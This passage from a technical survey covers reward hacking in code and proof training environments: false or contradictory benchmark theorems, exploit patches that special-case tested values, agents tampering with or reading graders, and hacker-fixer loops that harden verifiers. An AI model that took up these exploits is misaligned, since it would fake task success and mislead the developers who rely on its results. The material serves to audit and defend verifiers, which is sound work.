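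The tests can't rule out gaps they don't cover. They also reject some specifications for technical reasons, such as a failure to compile, even if the meaning is right. The method also needs good tests, which most newly generated tasks don't have.

### Contradictory and false theorems

A theorem usually has hypotheses H(x) and a conclusion G(x). Two kinds of defect have a simple test:

- **Contradictory hypotheses:** no x satisfies H(x), so the hypotheses prove `False`.
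- **A false statement:** some x satisfies H(x) but not G(x), so the negation has a proof.

Contradictory hypotheses in a theorem correspond to `requires false` in a program, and they let a model prove the theorem without doing the mathematics. A false statement does less damage because a sound checker will never accept a proof of it. The model gets no false successes, but all its attempts to prove the statement are wasted.

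Ammanamanchi and colleagues give an example from FormalMATH, a large Lean benchmark. The problem is to prove that n divides a_n, given a sequence whose terms a_d, summed over the divisors d of n, equal 2ⁿ for every positive n. The Lean version also assumes this equation for n = 0. Lean treats 0 as having no divisors, so the sum is 0, while 2⁰ is 1. The hypothesis therefore implies 0 = 1, and the theorem follows immediately.

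An early version of CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems, contained a false statement. Given 997 points in a plane, the task is to show that the segments between them have at least 1,991 different midpoints. The Lean version didn't require the points to be different. If all 997 are in the same place, there is only one midpoint, so the statement is false. A later version corrected it.

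Automatic searches for such errors are older than language models. Nitpick, a tool from 2010 for the proof assistant Isabelle, looks for small counterexamples, and Isabelle's Quickcheck tries random values. DeepSeek-Prover, a Lean proving system from 2024, applied the idea to training data made from competition problems that a model had translated into Lean. It tried to prove `False` from each statement's hypotheses and discarded the statement if it succeeded. It then searched for proofs of each remaining statement and its negation at the same time, so that it could stop early on false statements.

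Recent benchmarks still contain these defects. Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited overlapping benchmark versions, and their checkers found 79 counterexamples. Of these, 55 were in the full version of FormalMATH, about 1% of its 5,560 statements. The true number of false statements may be higher, because the checkers count only counterexamples they can prove.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected by hand 20 statements that were impossible to prove. Two proving models had solved none of the originals. After the corrections, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. The sample is small, but it shows that some failures came from the statements and not the models.

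A theorem can pass both tests and still be easier than the intended problem. Harmonic's Aristotle system solved a version of Erdős Problem 124 that was weaker than the one Erdős intended, and nobody had noticed the mistake until the system found a trivial proof. Neither test would have rejected this version, because its hypotheses didn't contradict each other and the statement was true. An unexpectedly short proof can be a warning, but some theorems do have short proofs, so someone still has to compare the statement with the original problem.

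## Attacking a test suite and checking each exploit against the reference

Software repair tasks usually come with a trusted reference fix, because the project's developers have already fixed the bug. Someone building training data can run this fix and a model's patch on the same inputs and compare the results. This comparison resolves many questions that a person or a model would otherwise have to judge.

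### From an attack to a blocking test

Suppose a function always returns 28 as the number of days in February. The issue, which is the written bug report, asks for 29 in leap years, and the tests check only 2023 and 2024. Both of these patches pass:

```
# Reference fix
def days_in_february(year):
    leap = year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
    return 29 if leap else 28

# Exploit
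def days_in_february(year):
    return 29 if year == 2024 else 28
```

A developer can find and block such exploits in seven steps:

1. Ask a model for patches that pass the tests without fixing the bug.
2. Run the tests and keep the patches that pass.
3. Compare the text of each passing patch with the reference fix, and discard copies.
4. Run the remaining patches and the reference on new inputs, called probes. For 2028, the reference returns 29 and the exploit returns 28.
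5. Write a test that should reject the exploit.
6. Run the new test on the reference, which must pass it.
7. Run the new test on the exploit, which must fail it.

The last two steps matter because a plausible test can be wrong or useless:

| Proposed test | Reference | Exploit | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 gives 29 | Passes | Fails | Blocks the exploit |
| 1900 gives 29 | Fails | Fails | Rejects the correct fix, since 1900 was not a leap year |
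| 2023 gives 28 | Passes | Passes | Blocks nothing |
| The text "2024" causes an error | Passes | Fails | Checks something the issue never asked for |

The test in the last row meets both conditions, but it would also reject a correct patch that accepts years written as text. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, add a condition that excludes it. In their definition, a test t is a witness against a patch s if

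t checks a requirement of the task ∧ t(reference) = pass ∧ t(s) = fail

A reference fix contains incidental choices that another correct fix could make differently. Yao and colleagues therefore derive each test from the task description and use the reference only to confirm that the test expects the right result. They cite an earlier tool, PatchDiff, that compared patches with the reference alone. Of the differing patches its developers reviewed, they could confirm only 28.6% as wrong.

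Before training starts, a developer can run the procedure with the attack to find which tasks accept wrong patches. They can also skip the attack and begin at step 3 with candidates a model has already produced.

### How many tasks accept a wrong patch

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, applied these steps to 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened subset of SWE-bench. The attacker received the issue, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, labelled as the answer it must not give, and could propose up to three patches per task. Claude Opus 5.5 then wrote a probe script for each task that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and marked those mentioned in the issue. Rajan ran each script twice on the reference to drop inputs with unstable results.

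Claude Sonnet 4, the first attacker, produced 127 patches, and 25 of them, across 14 tasks, passed the tests. On three of those tasks, every passing patch was a copy of the reference fix. The other 11 tasks (22.4%), which Rajan calls hackable, each had at least one passing patch that behaved differently from the reference. Some of the patches worked only for the values in the tests or only while a test was running, and others were partial fixes.

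| Attacker | Any patch passes | A passing patch differs from the reference | It differs on an input the issue mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.6% | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65.3% | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, reference hidden | 49.0% | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The figures for Sonnet 5.5 are averages of three runs. Every attacker faced the same tests, so a hackability rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. A single run also misses some hackable tasks. Sonnet 5.5 hacked 28 or 29 tasks in each run, but 35 different tasks (71%) across all three.

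The middle column probably overstates how many tasks accept a wrong patch, because a difference from the reference can be harmless. Rajan also read Sonnet 4's passing patches, and counting only those that looked like clear hacks gives 16.3%. Nobody read the 179 differing patches from Sonnet 5.5. With only a few probes, the check can also miss a difference that matters. The sample is narrow, since all 49 tasks come from two Python projects, astropy and django. Models from one family wrote both the attacks and the probes.

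Rajan also looked for signs of hackability in 134 public submissions to SWE-bench. The submissions solved the 28 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 hacked in its first run 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of this gap can be explained by whether Sonnet 5.5 could pass a task at all, with a good patch or a bad one. Grouping tasks that way gave a gap of 27.1 points, so the original gap is little evidence that the submitted models exploited weak tests. A modest effect remained when Rajan pooled the three runs and compared hackable tasks with other passable ones (p = 0.014).

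### Attackers that fix the bug

An attacker can fail to produce an exploit because it fixes the bug correctly. When the reference was hidden, 28 of Sonnet 5.5's 91 passing patches (31%) matched the reference fix, compared with 6 of 141 (4%) when the model could see the reference it had to avoid. It described one of the matching patches as the "minimal true fix". When a bug is small, the shortest patch that passes the tests is often the right one. The model may also have memorised some fixes, since the benchmark is public.

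If Rajan had counted every pass as an exploit, the rate with the reference hidden would have been 49% instead of 32%. A developer who discarded tasks on that basis would lose many whose tests had not been exploited.

The same problem arises in tasks where an agent works at a command line and a script grades the final state of the machine. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) ran more than 40,000 attacks on 1,860 such tasks, then attacked the 395 most promising ones again. They confirmed 331 as hackable and released 3,632 successful hacks. The most common type, found in 2,243 of the hacks, was a solution that passed the tests but contained no real logic.

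In the second round of attacks, 4,848 attempts passed. A model judged that 1,216 of them (25%) had solved the task properly, even though the prompt asked for a hack. The share varied widely between attackers:

| Attacker | Hacks | Proper solutions | Proper share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,119 | 1,027 | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,018 | 151 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,495 | 38 | 2% |

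Counting every pass as a hack would nearly double the total for Opus 4.6 and hardly change the total for Gemini.

Bercovich and colleagues also tested whether a model could detect hacks by reading the record of an attempt. At a threshold that flagged 5% of proper solutions, GPT-5.4 caught 82% of hacks when the record included the agent's reasoning, but 44% when it showed only the actions and their results. Tests that run the code are therefore more important when a developer has only a patch and no reasoning to read.

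Two follow-up papers by overlapping teams report the same 3,632 hacks but give different counts of hackable tasks. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) counts 323 out of 1,968 tasks (16%), while *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) counts 409 out of 1,860 (22%). For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used set of 89 tasks, the first paper gives 13 and the second 47. The difference probably comes from how each paper counts tasks that appear in more than one benchmark.

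### Blocking tests that do not block

After confirming an exploit, a developer needs to write a test that rejects it. Rajan had Sonnet 4 write such tests for 11 of the SWE-bench tasks and ran 111 of them on the reference fixes. The reference fixes failed 65 (61.9%) of the 105 tests that gave a clear result. A closer look at six of these tests found ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong import or an expected value that contradicted the function's documentation. Adding tests like these to a training environment would punish the model for fixing the bug correctly.

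Rajan also had a model judge whether each test would block its exploit, then checked the answers by running the tests. The judge said yes 92 times across four versions of the repair process. Execution could decide 61 of those cases:

| What happened when the test ran | Cases |
|---|---|
| Passed on the reference and failed on the exploit, as claimed | 31 |
| Failed on the reference | 14 |
| Passed on both | 16 |

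The judge was therefore right about half the time. Running each test on the reference beforehand removed the 14 that failed there, but even then only 26 of 42 decidable claims (62%) were correct. The remaining errors were tests that the exploit also passed, and a developer can find those only by running them on the exploit.

The errors accumulate across each task, because a task counts as repaired only when its tests block every known exploit. Eight of the 11 tasks had real exploits. Without the reference check, the judge reported seven of the eight as repaired, but execution confirmed only one.

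The execution checks also revealed two previously unnoticed bugs in Rajan's own code. First, the repair process read its exploits from a file that a later run had overwritten. As a result, in three of the four versions, 19 of the 20 exploits that the tests were meant to block differed from the confirmed ones. Second, a script applied the parts of a patch that fitted, silently dropped the rest and ran the tests anyway. A pipeline should stop when a patch doesn't apply in full, and it should treat a test that crashes as a failed check.

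Later repairs were more successful. The current version of the audit reports 324 wrong fixes in one training set. Of these, 290 now come with a test that passes on the reference and fails on the wrong fix. For the other 34, no generated test met both conditions.

### Wrong fixes in published training data

That training set comes from SWE-smith, a project that creates repair tasks by inserting bugs into working software. The project released 5,016 trajectories, which are records of an agent's actions on a task, and used them to fine-tune the coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B. Each trajectory was included because its patch passed the tests, so the patches are candidates that a real pipeline accepted.

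Rajan extracted 3,973 patches, of which 280 matched the reference fix. Rajan then took one of the remaining patches for each task in 12 repositories and ran it alongside the reference, and later did the same with trajectories from R2E-Gym, another public set of repair tasks.

| Result | SWE-smith | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Patches with a clear probe result | 873 | 485 |
| Differs from the reference on an input the issue describes | 169 (19.4%) | 81 (16.7%) |
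| Judged to be a wrong fix | 60 (6.9%) | 26 (5.4%) |

Most of the differences on SWE-smith were harmless, such as a different order of results. In 15 of these cases, the model's patch followed the issue more closely than the reference did. Rejecting every patch that differed from the reference would have removed the 60 wrong patches in the SWE-smith sample but also 109 others, 18 of which the reviewing model marked as unclear.

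The wrong fixes included a patch that special-cased the tested value and a login component that dropped two security checks. A separate experiment is needed to determine whether training on such patches does harm.

The 6.9% figure depends on the reviewer. A second model labelled 56 of the same 60 patches wrong, plus another 32, so the rate is 6.4% if both reviewers must agree and 10.5% if either is enough. Both were Claude models, as was a third that checked a smaller sample, and no person labelled any of these patches. The reviewed patches excluded exact copies of the reference and weren't drawn at random from all the repositories, so the rate doesn't apply directly to the whole dataset.

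A newer dataset, NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces, had fewer confirmed errors. Rajan's audit classified 9 of its 384 rewarded attempts (2.3%) as wrong fixes. The review was stricter for this dataset, so the lower figure doesn't prove that the data is cleaner.

The probes for SWE-smith cost $45.88 in model fees, or about five cents per patch. At that price a developer could afford to check every patch in a training set of this size.

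### Two audits of the same benchmark

Running two patches can show that they behave differently, but someone still has to decide which differences count as errors. Two audits of DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, show how much that decision matters.

In Yao and colleagues' system, one agent looks for unmet requirements and writes witness tests, and another checks each test against the task description. The system rejects a patch that fails at least one test the second agent considers valid. It rejected 1,240 of 2,848 patches that had passed DeepSWE's tests (43.5%). Over five benchmarks, it rejected 1,545 of 4,487 passing patches (34.4%), but only 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified.

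Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches from the DeepSWE leaderboard and confirmed 12 (0.9%) as wrong. The two audits look similar at an earlier stage, though, where 542 of Rajan's patches (40%) gave a different answer from the reference on a requirement stated in the task. Two models screened these 542 and both classified 47 as wrong. A stricter model review of those 47 confirmed 12, classified 20 as harmless and left 15 undecided.

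The audits covered different models and attempts, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, the gap between 43.5% and 0.9% seems to come largely from different standards of proof. Neither paper reports human labels for a random sample of the disputed patches. Those labels would show which figure is closer to the truth.

Yao and colleagues also tried to save money by reusing tests: once their system had confirmed a witness against one patch, it ran the same test on every other patch for that task. On three benchmarks, this recovered 72.4% of the full audit's rejections at 15.4% of the cost. But it also rejected many patches that the full audit had accepted, so only 49.2% of its rejections matched the full audit's. They mainly blame vague task descriptions, because a test can demand behaviour that the description only hints at. A test that correctly rejects one patch can therefore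 wrongly reject others.

Writing the extra tests in advance finds much less than the full audit. SWE-ABS, which strengthens a test suite before seeing any patch, recovered 9.9% of the audit's rejections on the same three benchmarks. Anyone who writes tests in advance has to guess how a model will go wrong.

### Loops that attack and repair

The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks by hand. Rajan then gave Sonnet 5.5 one attempt per task with the tests hidden and one with the tests visible, and the model hacked 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

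Zhong and colleagues automate the repair with three models: a hacker, a fixer and a solver. The hacker tries to pass the verifier without doing the task. If it succeeds, the fixer changes the verifier to reject that exploit. The solver then attempts the task legitimately, and the system keeps the change only if the solver still passes. The loop ends when the hacker fails three times in a row or the budget runs out.

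The loop finds more exploits when the hacker can read the verifier's code, which a model in training normally can't do, and when fixers working on different tasks can share repairs through a common pool.

The first test used KernelBench, in which a model writes fast programs for graphics processors. All the tasks share one verifier, so a single repair can protect every task. The loop ran on Gemini 3 Flash, and Zhong and colleagues then attacked the repaired verifier with stronger models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 62% to 0% when it followed published exploits, and from 76% to 0% when it worked unaided.

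Those zeros came from a final verifier that rejected every honest solution as well as every attack. To save time, Zhong and colleagues had replaced the solver with the fixed reference solution. It didn't use PyTorch's standard function for loading custom programs, so the loop couldn't detect when a repair blocked that function. After a model relaxed two of the repairs, the verifier accepted 98% of Gemini's honest solutions and still rejected all the attacks.

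On 77 tasks from Terminal-Bench, which mostly have their own tests, the full loop did less well:

| Attempts by Gemini 3.1 Pro that passed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided attacks | 39% | 17% |
| Attacks that followed published exploits | 50% | 39% |
| Honest attempts | 76% | 65% |

The solver didn't fully protect honest work here either. It attempts each repaired task once, so a repair survives if it accepts that one solution, even if it rejects other valid ones. For a task about debugging a statistical model, a fixer added a test that compared intermediate results with the reference. The test rejected solutions that used a slightly different but reasonable objective.

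Some tasks can't be fixed by changing the verifier. In one, the agent must overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but the grader can't distinguish the result from an ordinary deletion.

### Preparing for a stronger attacker

The later system by Zeng, Zhong and colleagues first moves the verifier to a separate sandbox and copies over only the files that the task asks the agent to produce, so the agent can no longer tamper with the grading software on its own machine. The system then runs a loop of attack and repair, with a weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna, in the main roles.

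Each repair has to pass three checks. A reviewer confirms that it doesn't weaken the existing tests or change the task. The system then replays known honest solutions, all of which must still pass. Finally, a solver attempts the task from scratch without any information about the repair. One repair passed all 11 replays but left out a file that a new solution needed, and only the fresh attempt revealed the mistake.

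The table shows how often attempts by Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, succeeded on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks.

| State of the tasks | Honest attempts | Unaided attacks | Attacks with known exploits | Attacks that can read the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Separate sandbox only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| After 15 rounds of repair | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

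The sandbox accounts for about two thirds of the drop in attack success from 69.9% to 12.1%. Using it doesn't require searching for exploits, so it is a sensible first step for anyone whose agents run on the same machine as the grader. Most of the remaining improvement came in the first five rounds, after which unaided attacks succeeded 13.1% of the time.

Repeated attack and repair also worked better than a single large repair. When Zeng, Zhong and colleagues collected up to 15 successful attacks and then repaired the verifier once, with the same checks on honest solutions, 24.5% of unaided attacks still succeeded. A repair can open a new gap, and repairing only once leaves no chance to find and fix it.

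Without the three checks, the success rate of unaided attacks fell further, to 7.5%, but honest success fell to 71.2%. Attack success alone is therefore a misleading measure of a verifier, since a stricter verifier rejects more honest solutions as well as more attacks.

These results are limited as evidence about training. The weaker model could solve all 102 tasks, so the method has not been tested on tasks beyond that model's ability. The attack rate is also per attempt. With three unaided attempts, Opus 5 still hacked 18 of the 102 tasks, and reinforcement learning makes many more attempts than that. The last column matters too, because a model that learns how its grader works over a long training run may end up resembling an attacker that has read the code.

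Some developers now routinely attack their own tasks while building them. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) describes a benchmark whose developers turned each successful attack into a new check and ran that check on both the attack and the reference solutions. One early attack reused stored answers to make a function appear 194 times faster, while the reference solution made it 38 times faster. The grader now changes the inputs on every timed call. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) introduces BenchJack, an agent that examines a whole benchmark and tries to get the highest score without solving any of its problems.

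*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on Xiaomi's models of that name, describes a similar process for training tasks. A "hack agent" attacked the tasks and the developers closed the gaps. They repeated this until the agent found no more exploits. A stronger agent might have found more, since in Rajan's results a stronger attacker found more than twice as many hackable tasks. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a training run whose developers audited the tasks beforehand and kept auditing as the agents improved. They merged 305 fixes across 114 repositories during the run. Some public task sets had leaked the names of hidden tests or left the reference solution where an agent could find it.

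### Testing the grader without an attacker

All these methods depend on a model's ability to find an exploit, but grader mutation needs no model. It introduces known errors into the reference's output and checks whether the grader rejects the result. Specification tests use altered outputs in much the same way.

Rajan tried this on 40 tasks from Terminal-Bench-Science, where the answer is a scientific result such as a fitted value or a reconstructed map. The changes included scaling the numbers, adding noise, shuffling rows and replacing values with blanks, which gave 780 damaged outputs. Five graders (12.5%) accepted outputs that were clearly wrong. Four allowed larger numerical errors than the task did. The fifth checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it accepted tables that were missing the locations of those values.

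Attacks had missed all five. Sonnet 5.5 had failed to hack any of them in one attempt, and a more persistent version, with up to an hour per task, scored zero on the four it finished. A loose tolerance helps only a model whose answer is already close to correct, so it is little use to an attacker looking for a way to avoid the work. The four graders with loose tolerances may therefore do little to encourage reward hacking, but they would still let inaccurate results into the training data.

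Rajan repaired four of the five graders so that they rejected all the damaged outputs and still accepted the reference. The fifth accepts a map with every value multiplied by 1.34. Fixing it requires an expert to decide how much error is reasonable, because standard methods for making such maps also underestimate the true values.

Ray applies a similar idea to reward functions before training starts. The method, called fuzzing, generates many wrong answers and runs them through two versions of a verifier, one with a planted bug and a stricter one. An answer that only the buggy version accepts points to a missing check. One verifier for short programs accepted 55 of 100 wrong answers. It accepted 26 once it required the program to return the right value instead of just printing it, and none after Ray added hidden tests. Ray planted the bugs, so these rates don't show how often real verifiers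 fail.

A smaller test used existing tools. Math-verify, an open-source checker for mathematical answers, accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, all of which mentioned the right number without giving it as the final answer. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60 wrong answers and all 40 correct ones. A validator for structured data accepted none of 80 wrong answers, but it had failed to read any of them.

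## Setting thresholds and counting false rejections

Any check that counts votes or gives a score needs a threshold, such as r, the number of objections out of 32 at which AlphaVerus rejected a translation. Aggarwal and colleagues used conventional settings throughout and did not tune them, so their results don't show how to choose r.

### Choosing the number of objections

Suppose that each of the 32 samples wrongly objects to a good translation 5% of the time and correctly objects to a bad one 30% of the time. Both rates are invented. If the samples are independent and p is the chance that one of them objects, then

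P(at least r objections) = Σ C(32, k) pᵏ (1 − p)³²⁻ᵏ, summed from k = r to 32

For r = 1 this simplifies to 1 − (1 − p)³². A rule that rejects on a single objection therefore discards about 81% of good translations, even though each sample judges them correctly 95% of the time. The table gives counts at other thresholds for 1,000 translations, of which 300 are bad.

| Objections needed to reject | Good translations discarded | Bad translations accepted | Good ones lost, of 700 | Bad ones kept, of 300 |
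|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 0.001% | 564 | 0 |
| 3 | 21% | 0.1% | 150 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 7% | 0.5% | 52 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2% | 1.9% | 14 | 6 |
| 6 | 0.5% | 5% | 3 | 15 |
| 8 | 0.01% | 21% | 0 | 64 |

Lowering the threshold from five to four removes four more bad translations and loses nearly 40 more good ones. That is worthwhile if keeping one bad translation does more harm than losing nine good ones. Lowering it further to three removes about one more bad translation and loses 98 more good ones, which is much harder to justify.

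The best threshold also depends on what share of the candidates are bad. If only 30 of the 1,000 translations were bad, lowering the threshold from five to four would lose about 130 good translations for each bad one it removed.

These figures are too optimistic if the samples tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the model misreads one in five bad translations, and each sample objects to those only 2% of the time and to the other bad ones 37% of the time. The average is still 30%, but a threshold of four now accepts about 20% of bad translations instead of 0.5%. Lowering the threshold to one would still accept about half of the misread translations.

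Correlation affects good translations too. Suppose one in ten good translations has an unusual form that 41% of samples object to, while only 1% object to each of the others. The average objection rate is still 5%, but a threshold of four discards practically all the unusual translations and almost none of the rest.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors. In one of them, the errors of nine judge models were so strongly correlated that the nine were worth about two independent votes. A standard formula for the effective number of votes is

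n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of votes and ρ is the average correlation between them. Nine votes are worth two when ρ is about 0.44. At that correlation, 32 votes are worth 2.2, and no number of votes is ever worth more than 2.3. Samples from a single model may be even more alike than the answers of nine different models. A developer with money left for this check would probably gain more from a different model, or from running the two programs, than from further samples.

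### Adding checks and putting them in order

Most pipelines combine several checks and reject a candidate if any of them objects. Take 1,000 candidates, 300 of them wrong, and three checks that each catch 60% of wrong candidates and reject 5% of correct ones. If their errors are independent, the numbers fall like this:

| | Correct candidates left | Wrong candidates left | Correct ones removed | Wrong ones removed |
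|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 700 | 300 | | |
| After one check | 665 | 120 | 35 | 180 |
| After two | 632 | 48 | 33 | 72 |
| After three | 600 | 19 | 32 | 29 |

Suppose 30% of 1,000 candidates are wrong, and every candidate must pass three checks. Each check accepts 40% of the wrong candidates it sees and rejects 5% of the correct ones. If the checks err independently, together they accept 0.4³, or 6.4%, of the wrong candidates and reject 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%, of the correct ones. The wrong share of the data falls from 30% to 3%. But the third check removes more correct candidates than wrong ones, and a fourth would remove about 30 correct candidates and 12 wrong ones.

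Shared blind spots make the result much worse. Suppose that none of the checks can detect 90 of the 300 wrong candidates, and that each check catches six in seven of the other 210. Each check still catches 180 of the 300, or 60%, so measuring the checks one at a time would give the same figures as before. But after all three, about 91 wrong candidates remain instead of 19, and they make up 13% of the data. A fourth check with the same blind spot would remove less than one wrong candidate and 30 correct ones. A different kind of check that caught 60% of the 90 the others miss would remove 54 wrong candidates.

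The mistranslation of R in AlphaVerus passed all three filters, but comparing outputs would have exposed it. A developer should therefore judge a new check by what it catches among candidates that have passed the existing ones.

If a candidate has to pass every check, the order of the checks affects the total cost but not which candidates survive. Suppose a rule costs a hundredth of a cent per candidate, running the code costs one cent, and a model vote costs 20 cents. With the rejection rates above and independent errors, running the cheapest check first costs $144 for 1,000 candidates, because the model votes on only 680 of them. Running the most expensive check first costs $208. When checks reject different shares of candidates, the cheapest order starts with the check that has the lowest ratio of cost to share rejected.

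If checking stops at the first rejection, the developer never learns whether the later checks would have rejected the same candidate. Running every check on a few hundred random candidates shows how often the checks reject the same ones.

*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes deterministic checks, which test conditions that every correct solution must meet, from judgements by a language model, which can reject valid solutions. When a language model rejects a candidate, the developer can run a second check before discarding it. A program that uses `assume(false)` to get past the verifier doesn't need one. In the example above, one check rejects 35 correct and 180 wrong candidates. A second check that restores 80% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones would return 28 correct candidates and 9 wrong ones to the data.

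### The correct solutions that checks discard

A developer can replace wrongly rejected solutions by generating more candidates, but the replacements won't have the same mix of solution types, because checks reject some kinds of correct solution more often than others. A solver is more likely to time out on a long proof. Strict statement matching rejects faithful specifications that are worded differently, and a comparison model may reject an unfamiliar approach.

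Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a model that judged answers without a reference rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. If a dataset started with equal numbers of correct answers from these two groups, the hard problems' share would fall from 50% to 34% after filtering. If the model then produced correct answers in the same proportions as its training data, the share would be about 12% after three rounds of filtering. The same compounding lets a trick spread through a self-improving loop, but here it removes the examples the model could learn the most from.

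Test suites discard correct work too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because the company's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any issue they found. The audit concluded that at least 59.4% of the 138 had faulty tests or descriptions that could cause a correct solution to fail:

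- **Narrow tests (35.5%)** require details of the implementation that the issue never mentions. For one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct patch that gives the function another name fails.
- **Wide tests (18.8%)** check for behaviour that the issue doesn't ask for. One set of tests came from a change that fixed three bugs, but the task describes only one of them.
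- **Other faults (5.1%)** did not fit either group.

The 59.4% figure applies only to these often-failed problems. If the other 362 had no faults, the rate for the whole benchmark would be about 16%, which is still high given that three experts had already reviewed every problem.

For training, how often tests are faulty on the problems that models usually fail may matter more than the overall rate. Developers often choose tasks that a model rarely solves, because it has the most to learn from them. Some of those tasks have a low pass rate only because their tests reject correct patches, so selecting for difficulty also selects for faulty tests.

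Faulty tests also affect which solutions are accepted. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. Such a test rejects solutions based only on the issue, so a training set built from the accepted patches would contain mostly solutions from models that remembered the original code.

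OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but a later OpenAI audit, cited by Rajan, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. The benchmark's maintainers repaired or retired about two thirds of the tasks, so the two groups probably used different standards. A figure for broken tasks is hard to interpret without a definition of "broken". Repairs can also introduce new false rejections. For example, most of the blocking tests that a model wrote for Rajan failed on the reference fix.

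### When a correct answer counts as wrong

A filter that rejects a correct candidate only leaves it out of the data. In reinforcement learning, the rejected answer stays in the batch with a reward of 0, and training can make the model less likely to give it again. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, shows how. The model gives several answers to the same question, and each answer receives an advantage:

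advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose that two of eight answers are correct:

| The checker accepts | Advantage of an accepted answer | Advantage of a correct but rejected answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct answers | +1.73 | | −0.58 |
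| One of them | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Neither | | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a model samples several answers to a question and two are correct. If the checker accepts only one of them, training discourages the other as strongly as it discourages the wrong answers. If the checker rejects both, every answer gets the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. This problem affects hard questions most, because the model produces few correct answers to them.

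In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured false rejections in mathematics, where the verifier is usually a set of rules that compares the final answer with a reference. They collected 226,000 answers that a widely used verifier had rejected and asked two language models to judge them again. Both models judged 38.5% of the answers correct. A manual review of 200 of these found only one mistake. Most of the false rejections came from differences in language, formatting or notation.

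The 38.5% is the share of rejected answers that were correct, so it isn't the false-rejection rate, which is the share of correct answers that were rejected. Xu and colleagues sampled four answers for each of more than 250,000 problems. If the verifier was right to accept nearly all the answers it didn't reject, the false-rejection rate would be about 10%.

That can still waste a lot of training. Early in a run with Qwen2.5-7B on difficult questions, the verifier found no correct answer for 50% of the questions, while the judging models found none for 35%. The 15% difference was questions that had at least one correct answer but gave Qwen2.5-7B no training signal. By the end of training, 46.7% of the questions had produced at least one false rejection.

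Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured how often rule-based verifiers reject correct answers. They took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematical datasets, generated two answers to each and had GPT-4o label the answers as correct or incorrect. GPT-4o's labels agreed closely with human judgements on 1,000 examples. Over 99% of the answers that the verifiers accepted were correct, but on average the verifiers rejected 14% of correct answers. This false-rejection rate reached 22% on a harder dataset and was higher for stronger models, whose answers to complex questions were harder to match by rule. A verifier that seems adequate at the start of training may therefore reject a larger share of correct answers as the model improves.

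Both teams added a small model that reviews only the answers that the rules reject. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, this raised the average score on six benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3 and increased training time by 25.7%. Gupta and Joshi report a gain of 2.6 to 2.8 points from TinyV, with 6% more time per step. They note that nobody has reported how many wrong answers TinyV accepts.

Theory offers some guidance on how to weigh the two kinds of error. Let a be the false-acceptance rate and b the false-rejection rate. If errors are random, the average reward for a correct answer is 1 − b and for a wrong answer is a. The difference between them is

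J = 1 − a − b

A model learns more slowly as J shrinks, stops learning at 0 and gets worse below 0. In the voting example, J is highest, at 0.96, with a threshold of five. But J gives the two errors equal weight, and one study that Gupta and Joshi cite suggests that false acceptances do more harm. With J fixed at 0.3, a model trained on code scored 14.6 when most errors were false acceptances and 16.0 when most were false rejections, compared with 20.8 without errors. This is a reason to prefer a threshold of four.

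A developer who knows both rates can also correct the reward. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive a replacement for the observed reward r:

corrected reward = (r − a) / (1 − a − b)

This averages 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Cai and colleagues also derive a method that needs only b, which they estimate during training by sending some rejected answers to a second verifier. Gupta and Joshi report that, with real verifiers, the corrections improved on rule-based rewards by 1.2 to 2.8 points.

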